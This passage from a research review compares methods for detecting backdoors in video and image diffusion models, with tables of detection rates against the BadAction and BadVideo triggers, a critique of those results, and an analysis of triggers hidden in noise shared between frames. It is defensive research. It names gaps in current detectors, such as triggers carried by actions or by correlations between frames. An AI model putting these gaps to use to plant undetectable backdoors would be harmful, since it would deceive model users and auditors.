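| Sum of squares, DisDet, TERD's noise test | The starting noise | None |
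| Elijah, PureDiffusion, Diff-Cleanse, TERD's model test | The model's response to patterns in the noise | Probably none, because they search the wrong input |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Noise predictions during generation | Detects prompt triggers in image models, but has no reported results for video |

Generating the noise in-house doesn't protect an operator here either. Some ideas behind these methods might carry over to other inputs, but the details would have to change. For example, Diff-Cleanse looks for patterns that make a model repeat the same picture, but BadVideo's outputs still follow their prompts, so they differ even when they share a hidden target.

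Wu and colleagues tested two detectors made for image generators. T2IShield examines how a model links the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. UFID makes small random changes to the input and checks whether the outputs stay unusually alike. The test used 100 triggered and 100 clean samples, and the detectors caught these shares of the triggered ones:

| Trigger | T2IShield | UFID |
|---|---|---|
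| Picture or text alone (six older attacks) | 86–100% | 34–54% |
| Actions | 50% | 18% |
| Actions and text | 14% | 11% |
| Actions and picture | 38% | 10% |
| Actions, text and picture | 38% | 15% |

The low scores are unsurprising because neither detector inspects the actions. Some of UFID's results are worse than they look. The researchers set the detectors to flag 5 per cent of clean samples, but UFID's reported precision for the three-part trigger implies that it flagged 35 per cent of them, more than twice the share of triggered samples it flagged.

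The researchers conclude that BadAction bypasses existing detection methods, a broad claim to base on two detectors. T2IShield has also performed poorly on prompt triggers in image models, which it was designed to detect. Its two versions averaged 54 and 57 per cent accuracy in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, where guessing would score 50.

Methods that follow the whole course of generation look more promising, because they don't depend on where the trigger is. *Backdoor Sentinel* found that some backdoors disturb the predictions early and others only in the middle or later, so a detector that examines just the first step can miss the later ones. It also did well on backdoors that change only a small patch of the picture, which is encouraging for detecting BadVideo, whose targets are often small details of the scene. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*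 (2026) similarly learns how generation normally proceeds and flags prompts whose generation departs from this. It then finds the trigger by replacing words with others that carry little meaning. The same substitution could in principle work on a sequence of movements, but the method is for text-to-image models.

Researchers planted all of these video backdoors themselves, so the studies don't show how common they are in the models people download. *Backdoor Sentinel* proposes audits by government agencies or by the platforms that offer many companies' models.

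### Noise shared between frames

Because a video has many frames, its noise can be designed in ways that a single image's can't. Ge and colleagues gave the frames of a clip partly the same noise, and Diffusion Forcing gives each frame its own noise level. In principle, either method could carry a backdoor trigger. As of December 2026, no published attack or defence appears to use either.

The nearest related work, *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026), concerns accidental errors. It inserts a small disturbance into earlier frames and tracks how later frames change, with all other randomness held fixed. The aim is to make models more robust, not to plant or detect a backdoor.

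A trigger that consisted only of a correlation between frames would pass any test that examines one frame at a time, as PYoCo's noise does, but comparing frames should easily expose it. If two frames have n independent noise values each, their measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For colour frames of 64 × 64 pixels, that is 0.009, so even a correlation of 0.05 would be more than five standard deviations from zero. If a model was trained on shared noise, the defender would have to compare the measured correlation with the one its developers intended, which gives developers another reason to publish their noise rule.
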